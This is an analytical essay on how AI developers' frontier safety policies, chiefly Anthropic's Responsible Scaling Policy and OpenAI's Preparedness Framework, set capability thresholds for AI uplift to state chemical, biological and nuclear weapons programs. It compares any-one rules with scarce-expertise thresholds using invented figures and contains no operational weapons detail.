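# Combining Several Kinds of AI Uplift into One Capability Threshold for State Weapons Programs

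## State weapons programs, AI uplift and capability thresholds

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will handle models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of capability, set in advance by the developer, at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

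Many thresholds concern people who could not make such a weapon on their own, such as a small malicious group with science degrees. State programs are a harder case. These are weapons efforts run or backed by a government, with their own staff, money and facilities, and they may already know most of what a model could teach them. A model might still save a program time, cut its costs, increase its output, help it stay hidden, stand in for specialists it cannot hire, or suggest designs its staff would not have found. It might also provide several of these benefits at once, each to a modest degree. A threshold for state programs has to combine these effects into a decision about safeguards.

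### What a capability threshold does

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an unusually explicit definition of a capability threshold. It is a prespecified level of capability that would meaningfully increase risk under the existing safeguards, which therefore need to be upgraded. Each threshold has its own required safeguards, some against misuse by the model's users and others against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, the policy's default was to act as though the model had crossed it.

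OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level, and accepted that Astra required stronger safeguards.

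Some thresholds bind developers more tightly than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In its example from American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A hypothetical risk threshold for AI would be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack with over 10,000 deaths by more than one in 100,000. A capability threshold would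 instead name an ability, such as halving the time that one stage of a weapons program takes.

Evaluators can test a model for a capability, but the risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many governments want the weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how ready other countries are to respond. The risk can therefore rise or fall while the model's capability stays the same. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk that is easier to evaluate, and they propose using risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

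### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than with a stated baseline, which is the tools and knowledge the evaluator assumes the actor has anyway. In the simplest case, it is the result with the model minus the result without it. A controlled trial can measure both results by comparing a group that uses the model with a similar group that does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that relies on such trials.

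Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for the change in performance between model versions. Such a comparison doesn't include a person working without AI, so it can't measure uplift as defined above.

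A usable baseline has to specify both the actor and the tools they have. Anthropic assumed, for the lower of its two CBRN thresholds in 2025, that attackers had funding, up to a year to devote to the effort, no specialised expertise at the start and the online resources available in 2023. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That date may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) doesn't name a year and uses actors who make little or no use of AI as its baseline.

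Whether the same model crosses a capability threshold can depend on the year used as the baseline. Suppose the threshold is a saving of 10 months, and one stage of a program takes 24 months with the tools of 2021, 20 months with the tools of 2023, and 12 months with a new model. The model crosses the threshold if the baseline is 2021, because it saves 12 months, but not if the baseline is 2023, because it then saves only 8.

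A baseline that moves forward with the technology causes a different problem. Suppose the developer's earlier models cut stage B from 20 months to 18, then 16, then 14, and the new one cuts it to 12. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, every release saves two months and none comes near the threshold, although together they save eight. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as a baseline for this reason, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which shifting baselines let total risk grow undetected.

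Fixed baselines also have a drawback. As the baseline year recedes, a program can get more help from other sources, including models that anyone can download. A new model that adds nothing to that help will still show a large uplift against 2023, and safeguards on it may prevent little. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that its comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. It kept the date to see how much total risk the current generations of models were creating. That seems a reasonable aim, but it is different from finding out what a single release adds.

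### How a state program differs from a novice

A model that explains, plans and corrects mistakes could give a novice some of the basic knowledge they lack, but a state program can hire people who already have it. David Franz's *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Six Weapons Systems*, a table for the US National Academies, rates both states and non-state groups. For biological weapons, it gives states "many" technical experts and good access to materials, and non-state groups "very few" experts and poor access. Franz considers technical capability a limitation there for non-state groups but not for states. For nuclear weapons, he considers it a limitation for both. His labels are coarse and reflect one specialist's view, but they suggest that the obstacles a state program faces depend on the weapon.

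Experts also get a different kind of help from a model. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect specialists in the relevant field to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic competence. They add that states may gain less than others in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with skilled staff, private data and advanced facilities.

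In a hypothetical case, a model raises a novice group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and a state program's from 60% to 75%. The novice group's chance grows tenfold but by less than one percentage point, while the state program's grows by only a quarter but by fifteen points. Which uplift is larger therefore depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for each group of users, which at least keeps readers from applying the novice figure to a state program.

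OpenAI's two biological and chemical thresholds of 2025 follow a similar division. High covers models that help novices create known threats. A model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Plenty of help to a state program falls between the two, such as letting experienced staff produce a known threat sooner and at lower cost.

### The dimensions of uplift

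An uplift dimension is one way a weapons program can benefit from AI. Six dimensions cover most of what a model might do for a state.

*Time* is the number of months the program needs to reach a given result. A threshold should specify whether this covers one stage or the whole program, because finishing a stage early does not always bring the final date forward.

*Cost* is the money needed to achieve that same result, including money spent on failed attempts. A 10% saving may matter little to a rich government but could determine whether a poorer one starts a program.

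*Scale* is how much the program can produce in a year, or how many lines of work its staff can pursue at once. OpenAI's framework includes both scale and cost in its test for whether a harm is "net new". A harm is net new if it could not have been caused at that scale, for that cost or by that actor with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

*Concealment* is the program's ability to keep inspectors and foreign intelligence services from finding it, measured by the chance of detection before a given date. This matters to states because large sites are conspicuous. Franz marks state nuclear and chemical programs as having a detectable signature, but for smaller groups he puts only "maybe". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models concealment as a gap between a proliferator's power to conceal and a detector's power to observe, so an AI model that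 helps both equally might leave the chance of detection roughly unchanged.

*Expertise* here means scarce expertise, measured by the number of specialists the model replaces. A program with two hundred trained scientists may still lack the three people who have done a particular job before, and money is not always enough to recruit them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* raises the possibility that language models could soon substitute for the skilled personnel that nuclear programs have traditionally relied on.

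*Novelty of design* is the ability to design a new weapon that current defences may not cover. It has no good unit of measurement. Evaluators can count workable new designs, but one design may matter more than ten others, and most evaluators would probably settle for a yes-or-no judgement.

### From six units to one decision

The table gives an invented program's position without a model and with it.

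| Dimension | Unit | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | months to completion | 60 | 52 |
| Cost | millions of dollars | 200 | 175 |
| Scale | units of output per year | 100 | 115 |
| Concealment | chance of detection before completion | 50% | 43% |
| Expertise | scarce specialists needed | 10 | 8 |
| Novelty of design | workable new designs | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six rows improve, each by between an eighth and a fifth. None of these improvements looks alarming alone, but it is much less clear whether they are alarming together. They can't simply be added, because eight months and 25 million dollars are in different units. Converting them to percentages doesn't solve the problem, since a fifth fewer specialists and a fifth more output may have very unequal consequences. The rows also overlap. A program that needs fewer specialists pays fewer salaries, and one that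 finishes sooner gives inspectors less time to find it, so a simple total could count one improvement twice.

Before releasing a model, the developer has to decide whether the stronger safeguards apply. It can define several capability levels, as OpenAI does, but it still has to make a yes-or-no decision at each one. Applying the safeguards unnecessarily restricts legitimate scientists and costs the developer money, while failing to apply them when they are needed leaves a government's weapons program with help they were meant to prevent.

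Such a threshold can take five main forms. Under an any-one rule, the form of Anthropic's 2025 CBRN-4 threshold, a model crosses the threshold if its gain on any one listed dimension is large enough. A scarce-expertise threshold, such as Anthropic's 2026 CB-2, depends only on whether the model can do the work of rare specialists. A composite score combines ratings on several dimensions into one number, which is compared with a cut-off. An outcome threshold limits the amount or probability of harm, whatever combination of gains causes it. Under overall judgement, a group of experts weighs all the evidence without a formula and defends a verdict.

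## Thresholds that any one kind of help can trigger

An any-one rule gives each dimension of uplift its own limit. Let uᵢ be the gain that a model gives a program on dimension i, and let tᵢ be the limit for that dimension, in the same unit. The model crosses the threshold if

uᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one i.

Dividing each gain by its limit gives a ratio without units. The model crosses the threshold when the largest ratio is 1 or more, whatever the other ratios are. The table shows these ratios for the invented program with five modest gains, using invented limits.

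| Dimension | Gain from the model | Limit | Gain ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 months | 12 months | 0.67 |
| Cost | $25 million | $50 million | 0.50 |
| Scale | 15 units a year | 50 units a year | 0.30 |
| Concealment | 7 percentage points | 15 percentage points | 0.47 |
| Expertise | 2 specialists | 4 specialists | 0.50 |
| Novelty of design | 0 designs | 1 design | 0 |

The largest ratio is 0.67, so this model stays below the threshold. A model that gave the program one workable new design and no other help would cross it.

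Anthropic's 2025 policy contains an any-one rule with numerical thresholds, though it decides when to retest a model, not when to safeguard it. A model was due a comprehensive assessment if it had improved fourfold in "effective compute" or if six months of better fine-tuning and prompting methods had accumulated. Effective compute expresses better performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. A model with a factor of 3.9 after five months met neither condition. The rule has no provision for such near misses, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order the assessment.

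### What CBRN-4 asked for

Anthropic's CBRN-4 is the fullest published threshold of this kind for state programs. Added on March 31, 2025, it covers models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs with relevant expert teams. Anthropic gave three examples: "novel weapons design, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatic reduction in technical barriers". It expected such a model to need a higher grade of safeguards, ASL-4, which it had not yet published. It did not say how much money or how many staff make a program moderately resourced. The phrase presumably excludes the richest programs, which can already buy much of what a model offers.

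Evaluators could test each example differently. For novel design, they could ask specialists whether the model had produced a workable idea that a competent team would have missed. For acceleration, they could time an experienced team on a harmless stand-in task, with and without the model. For technical barriers, they could check whether a weaker team now gets past a step that used to stop it. The examples also require effects of different sizes, since acceleration has to be substantial and the fall in barriers dramatic, while novel design has no qualifier.

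It is unclear whether CBRN-4 is strictly an any-one rule. The "or" suggests that one of the three is enough, but Anthropic introduced them with "such as", which makes them examples of substantial uplift, not a complete list. An evaluator could argue that a large saving in cost counts too, or even that several moderate gains together amount to substantial uplift. The any-one reading seems more natural, since each example describes help that would be serious by itself.

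An appendix to the policy gives a much narrower working definition. It sets a single test, which is whether the model can raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

The definition is usually stricter than the list, so a model can cross the threshold in the list without meeting the definition. Suppose an experienced program needs 20 months for stage A, and a model cuts this to 10, but a junior team with the same model still fails at stage B. The model crosses the threshold in the list because it has substantially accelerated an existing process, but it does not meet the definition because it has not brought the junior team anywhere near world class. The opposite case is hard to construct, because a model that turned beginners into a world-class team would almost automatically have lowered technical barriers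 dramatically, which also crosses the threshold in the list.

The definition also starts from people at the beginning of their careers, while the threshold is about programs that already have relevant experts. A test on junior biologists could easily miss the speed and breadth that Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain. The definition covers only biology, although CBRN-4 also covers nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons. For those three, evaluators had nothing more exact than the list.

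The definition does have the advantage of combining different gains, since a world-class team works faster, wastes less money and makes fewer mistakes than a junior one. A model could close most of the gap through many moderate improvements, and all of them would count. But few evaluators will have observed a world-class bioweapons team, so they would have to estimate how well one performs. Anthropic also set no time limit or budget for the junior team, unlike for the attackers in its lower CBRN threshold. Its 2026 policy replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold that depends on scarce expertise.

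### OpenAI's two routes to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biology if it meets either of two criteria. One is that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities place in their most serious class. The other is that, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole cycle of making a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a model at this level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

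OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, defines Tier 3 for CBRN risks by the same two routes. Tier 2 matches the High level. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that give experts "minor uplift" or lower barriers for them. The gap between High and Critical therefore remains, since a model that saves an experienced program ten months on a known weapon gives more than minor uplift but fits neither Tier 2 nor Tier 3.

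The automation route measures what the model can do alone, not how much it helps a person. Its threshold is also very high. A model that did nine-tenths of the work would fall short, even though a state has technicians who could do the rest. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity requires automation, although models might massively boost human attackers before they automate anything. An any-one rule responds only to the kinds of help on its list, so it can miss a very large gain of another kind.

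OpenAI's 2025 framework lists nuclear capability as a subject for research, with no High or Critical level. Part of its description is the ability to significantly accelerate a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". That part requires both speed and concealment, so a model that accelerated the work but exposed it to inspectors would not fit, although it would if the two were joined by "or".

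People can misread these rules even when the "or" is in capitals. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity also requires only one of two abilities: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September 2026, its explanation described only the first ability. But Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* said the tougher safeguards applied to models with both. A developer that made the same mistake would apply the safeguards too rarely.

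### Which OpenAI text is current

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which may change these definitions. It said it was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels the framework describes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Constantin added that outside organisations would take part in the revision.

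No new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to have been public by early December 2026. The Astra announcement of September 1 still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and OpenAI kept using the old levels. On October 30 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, and rated it High for biological and chemical risk, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported. On November 5 it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical for cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

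OpenAI has since changed other parts of its safety process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes safety cases and a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. An essay of November 30 proposes capability thresholds for the whole industry. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that these would rest mainly on perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI treats as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Such a general measure gives little information about what a model adds to a weapons program, and the essay's proposal is separate from the rewrite. For biology, the newest published wording is therefore still Tier 3 of May 2026, which repeats the Critical level of April 2025.

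### The case for the rule

The main attraction of an any-one rule is that the developer doesn't have to decide how many months are worth a million dollars. Setting the limits still involves a rough comparison, because saving 12 months and saving $50 million have the same consequence under the rule. But the developer makes that comparison only once for each limit and doesn't have to rank every possible mixture of smaller gains. The rule also avoids double counting, because it never adds overlapping gains.

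Evaluators can also check the dimensions separately. One team can time experienced staff while another judges new designs, and neither has to wait for the other's results. Some of OpenAI's recent tests suit this approach. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model has to develop new methods in computational biology, with novelty graded separately from accuracy. Another, by the firm Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. Neither directly tests for the Critical level, but what they measure is fairly close to its two routes.

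Once a model reaches one limit, the developer can stop testing and apply the safeguards. Clearing a model takes more work, because the developer has to show that it is below every limit, including the one for novelty, which is hard to measure. This difference matters more if the developer treats a model as crossing a threshold when it cannot rule this out, as OpenAI says it has sometimes done. One dimension that nobody can measure well is then enough to trigger the safeguards, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

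This approach assumes that the limits are clear enough to check. AI Lab Watch points out that OpenAI's High level for biology does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The words "substantially" and "dramatic" in CBRN-4 are equally vague. If any one kind of help can trigger a threshold, the developer doesn't have to compare different kinds, but it still has to choose a number, or something nearly as definite, for each one.

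Developers often use several tests as evidence for one level. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological tests. Infobae reports that the model passed the mark for High capability on three of the four evaluations that had one, and that OpenAI kept its rating at High. On one of these evaluations, a test of knowledge about biological risk, it scored 85% against a mark of 80%. Refusals counted as correct answers so that safety training would not hide what the model knew. Passing these marks doesn't automatically settle the rating, because OpenAI's framework also calls for a judgement of all the evidence. A rule that any one kind of uplift is enough to trigger the threshold would leave less room for that judgement.

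The strongest reason for the rule is that weakness on other dimensions cannot cancel a dangerous strength. Suppose assessors rate a model from 0 to 10 on all six dimensions, giving it 10 for novelty of design and 1 for everything else. Its average is 2.5, which looks harmless, but it crosses the threshold under an any-one rule with a limit of 8 on each dimension. This seems right for a state program that has money, staff and facilities but lacks only a workable design, because it would matter little to that program whether the model also made purchasing cheaper.

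### Several gains just below their limits

The main objection to this kind of threshold is that it misses models that come close to several limits without reaching any. Suppose Model X saves the program 11 months and $45 million, adds 45 units of yearly output, cuts the chance of detection by 14 points and replaces three specialists, while Model Y saves 12 months and does nothing else. Under the limits in the table, only Y crosses the threshold, although X saves only one month less and is far ahead on four other dimensions.

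Almost any government would prefer X to Y. How much more dangerous X is depends on how its gains combine, but it is hard to think of a program for which Y's extra month would outweigh everything else. The developer would still restrict Y and release X without the stronger safeguards. The rule can therefore rank two models in the wrong order, as well as miss some borderline cases.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the dimensions. Suppose a model saves seven months on each of two consecutive stages, so the program finishes 14 months early. The model crosses a 12-month limit for the whole program but not a 12-month limit for each stage. Dividing the dimensions more finely can therefore weaken the rule while making it look more thorough, unless the developer also lowers the limits.

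The words "such as" in CBRN-4 might have let evaluators count a group of moderate gains as substantial uplift. But evaluators would then have had to abandon the rule that any one kind of help can trigger the threshold in exactly the cases where that rule fails, and Anthropic gave no method for deciding when a group of gains was large enough.

### Setting the limits lower

Defenders of the rule can reply that the developer should set lower limits. This works, and we can calculate how much lower under a simple assumption. Suppose a developer wants to catch every model whose ratios of gain to limit add up to 2 or more. The model in the table has a total of about 2.4. A single workable new design triggers the rule, so the total for any model that doesn't trigger it must come from the other five dimensions. If five ratios add up to at least 2, at least one of them must be 0.4 or higher. Cutting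 those five limits to 40% of their original values therefore catches every such model. Cutting them by half isn't quite enough, because a model with five ratios of 0.45 has a total of 2.25 but would stay below all of the halved limits.

However, the rule now applies to much weaker models. The limit for time falls from 12 months to 4.8, so a model that saves five months and does nothing else triggers the stronger safeguards. Its total is about 0.4, a fifth of the level that worried the developer. If the list had more dimensions, the limits would have to fall further and the rule would apply to even weaker models.

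How much this matters depends on how the safeguards affect ordinary users. GPT-Rosalind-6 gives some idea, because it has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer requests and is open only to approved organisations. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, according to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. Some of Astra's refusals are presumably intended, but legitimate researchers without approval still get a less useful tool. Approved access reduces this problem, which makes lower limits easier to defend than if everyone had to be restricted.

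Other safeguards also burden the developer. Amelia Glaese, who oversees safety at OpenAI, said Astra's extra security measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", Business Standard reported. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computation they need, according to Constantin. A lower limit at the Critical level could be a far greater burden, because under the 2025 framework it might halt a model's development over a saving of five months.

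Anthropic has already loosened some of its triggers. Until October 2024, its policy called for a full round of testing after three months of accumulated improvements. The company extended this to six months because the shorter interval had pushed staff to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. In the same revision, it stopped treating an early level of autonomous capability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards because it had concluded that the level did not warrant them. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer below its thresholds because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. None of these triggers concerned state weapons programs, but the changes suggest that a developer who sets limits low as a precaution may later raise them when the drawbacks become clear.

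An easier remedy is to leave the limits alone and give someone the power to act when a model falls just below one. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this by allowing the Responsible Scaling Officer to restrict further training of such a model until stronger safeguards were in place. The same power could cover a model like X, which has several gains close to their limits. But the rule would not specify which of these models call for action, so the decision would rest on one person's judgement.

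## A single threshold on scarce expertise

A developer can avoid the problem of several near misses by setting a threshold on only one dimension. The argument is that a single input often limits the whole program. Suppose a program has money, laboratories and two hundred trained staff, but nobody who can solve the central design problem at stage C. A model that halves the cost of stage A and the length of stage B gets the program to stage C sooner, but the program still can't get past it unless the model also solves the design problem. On this view, the threshold should measure help with the design problem, and the developer can ignore gains elsewhere.

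Anthropic bases its current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on this argument, with scarce expertise as the limiting input. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, calls rare expert talent "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons".

Scarce expertise is a plausible basis for a single threshold. A government can buy equipment and train ordinary staff within a few years, but it can't quickly produce someone with twenty years of experience in a narrow field. The few people who have that experience may refuse to help, and their colleagues may notice if they stop publishing. A model that could do their work would remove these obstacles for any program that got access to it.

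Saving time or money usually makes a weapons program faster or cheaper, whereas lacking a specialist can prevent it from finishing at all. A threshold on expertise therefore focuses on programs that would otherwise fail. The developer also has to assess only one kind of uplift, so it never has to compare months with dollars.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with only a basic technical background. The higher, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In version 3.0, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The definition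 did not specify the kind of help, so a large saving in time or a much cheaper process could count if the help was significant and the weapon harmful enough.

Anthropic narrowed the threshold in version 3.3, on May 26. The current wording appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, but presumably dates from May, because the changelog lists no July change to CB-2. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare human experts whose scarcity is, in Anthropic's view, the main obstacle to novel weapons today. Anthropic describes a hypothetical well-resourced team that could use the model to carry out the whole process, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

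According to the footnotes, the weapons are ones whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than COVID-19's. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs. The "small number" of specialists might be hundreds, and "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic offers most of these details as examples, not strict limits, but they describe a fairly cheap team. Millions of dollars is a small budget for a government, and recent PhDs are much easier to hire than the expert teams that CBRN-4 assumed a program already had. The new test is close to the one for junior biologists in the appendix to Anthropic's 2025 policy, so a narrow working definition has more or less become the threshold.

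| | CBRN-4 (March 2025) | CB-2 in version 3.0 (February 2026) | CB-2 in version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | novel chemical and biological | novel chemical and biological |
| Who receives the help | moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | threat actors, such as moderately resourced expert-backed teams | a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
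| Help required | substantial uplift | significant help | doing the work of a world-leading specialist |
| Potential harm | not stated | far beyond COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The May revision lowered the level of harm required to cross CB-2, but it also required that a model be able to replace specialists. A model that halves the time an expert team needs to develop a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but leaves the team dependent on its specialists, would probably have crossed CB-2 in February but does not cross it now. A model that can replace a specialist, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, would have stayed below CB-2 in February but crosses it now. Models will probably speed up specialists well before they can replace them, so my guess is that models will cross the revised threshold later overall, despite the lower level of harm.

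Version 3.0 had already dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with the words "state programs", and none of the thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about those weapons. Anthropic still has states in mind, though. In its February 2026 risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models, it says it is focused on moderately well-resourced programs and cites evidence that some governments run secret ones. In a later post on biology safeguards, it cites the US intelligence community's view that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programs.

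The new wording also changes which state programs count in deciding whether a model crosses CB-2. A program that already employs world-leading specialists doesn't need to recruit one, so a model can't cross the threshold by making that program faster or more productive, however large the gain. If the model crosses because of what it does for a team of recent PhDs, though, the resulting safeguards also hinder the experienced program.

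Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses, and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. Its recommendation for the whole industry is more demanding, in that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to reliably bypass safeguards or to cause catastrophic harm with a stolen model.

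Version 3.4 appears to have been the policy's latest version in early December 2026. On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The critics it names object to a race towards AI that can build itself. This suggests that the activated part is more likely to concern the threshold on automated research than CB-2, but this is only an inference.

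### Faster weapons research as a separate threshold

Anthropic's policy still covers help that speeds up experts, under a separate threshold for automated research and development (R&D). A model crosses it by fully automating, or otherwise dramatically accelerating, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples include weapons development, energy, robotics and AI. Nuclear weapons research could fall under this threshold, because the threshold isn't limited to chemistry and biology. The recommended safeguards explicitly cover users backed by top-tier states.

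For now, however, Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D under this threshold. It gives three sensible reasons: current models are probably strongest in that field, their abilities there are easier to assess, and rapid progress in AI could bring on all the other threats very quickly. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled its pace, plausibly because of automation. Neither condition gives direct information about weapons. A model might double the pace of a weapons laboratory while speeding up AI research by much less, and these evaluations would not detect it.

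Anthropic's measure of AI progress would work poorly for weapons programs. Under its July revision, the threshold is not met if AI progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. This suits a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But suppose new sanctions would have halved the pace of a weapons program, and a model lets it continue at the old pace. A similar threshold would not be met because the program did not accelerate, even though it received substantial uplift.

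METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, raised a related objection in its review of the AI R&D section of the February risk report. It thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI R&D before fully automating it. The same objection applies to CB-2, because a model may help specialists a great deal before it can replace them.

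### The June 2026 verdict on Mythos 5

The first difficult case for the new wording came within two weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated June 9, covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners.

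Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

These two findings are compatible under the May wording, because a model can make a capable team much faster and more thorough while the team still needs its specialist. They would have been much harder to reconcile under the February wording, because "significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean nearly the same thing. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the February threshold, which also required weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In its summary of the uplift, Anthropic does not specify how harmful the weapons would be.

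The timing could still raise suspicion, since Anthropic changed the threshold just before publishing a verdict that depended on it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi expects AI companies to modify or otherwise ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat a model as having crossed the threshold when it is obviously risky but technically falls short.

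The second prediction fits the June case quite well. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers, which are filters that detect risky requests, for biology and chemistry, although it had judged that the model did not cross CB-2. It also lowered the level of harm in the same revision that narrowed the kind of help, which would be an odd choice if its only aim had been to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold. But the CB-2 verdict did not require the new classifiers, so another developer with the same rule and test results could have released the model without them.

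Anthropic has since reached similar verdicts. In July it judged that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and in September it concluded the same about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

### Gains that do not count

Apart from harm, CB-2 depends only on whether the model can replace the specialist. In the invented program with five modest gains, the eight months and $25 million saved, the extra output, and the lower chance of detection do not count. The fifth gain, needing eight scarce specialists instead of ten, may not count either, because the model must let a team complete the whole process without the specialist, and this program still needs eight. A model that does a specialist's job at stage A but fails at stage B would stay below CB-2 on the most natural reading.

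CB-1 and CB-2 also leave out a model that lets an experienced state program produce twice as much of a known weapon. CB-1 covers known weapons, but only for people with basic technical backgrounds, and the safeguards recommended at that level are aimed at individuals and relatively small teams. CB-2 covers stronger actors, but only for novel weapons. OpenAI's High and Critical levels leave a similar gap.

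Experts already get some of this uncounted help. According to hugobowne, in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic found that information from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could save even experts substantial time. This supported the conclusion that the model had probably crossed CB-1. For the February risk report, specialists spent two days discussing ideas for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4.6. They generally agreed that it increased the speed and breadth of research, but it could not consistently produce genuinely new insights. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the February threshold, so the company seems to have given speed and breadth limited weight even before the new wording excluded them.

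Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the May revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The February report describes that threat as a major project to build something more dangerous than any known weapon, with AI filling roughly the role of a team of world-class experts. A model that only reads papers faster or drafts purchase orders does not fill that role.

In the February report, Anthropic also warned that safeguards covering every use relevant to novel weapons could seriously hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth that loss to society. Most of the work that leads to a novel weapon resembles ordinary biology, so a rule that counted every hour saved might restrict most of the field. This seems to me the best argument for the narrow threshold, and it holds even if expertise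 is slightly less decisive than Anthropic believes.

### Programs with a different bottleneck

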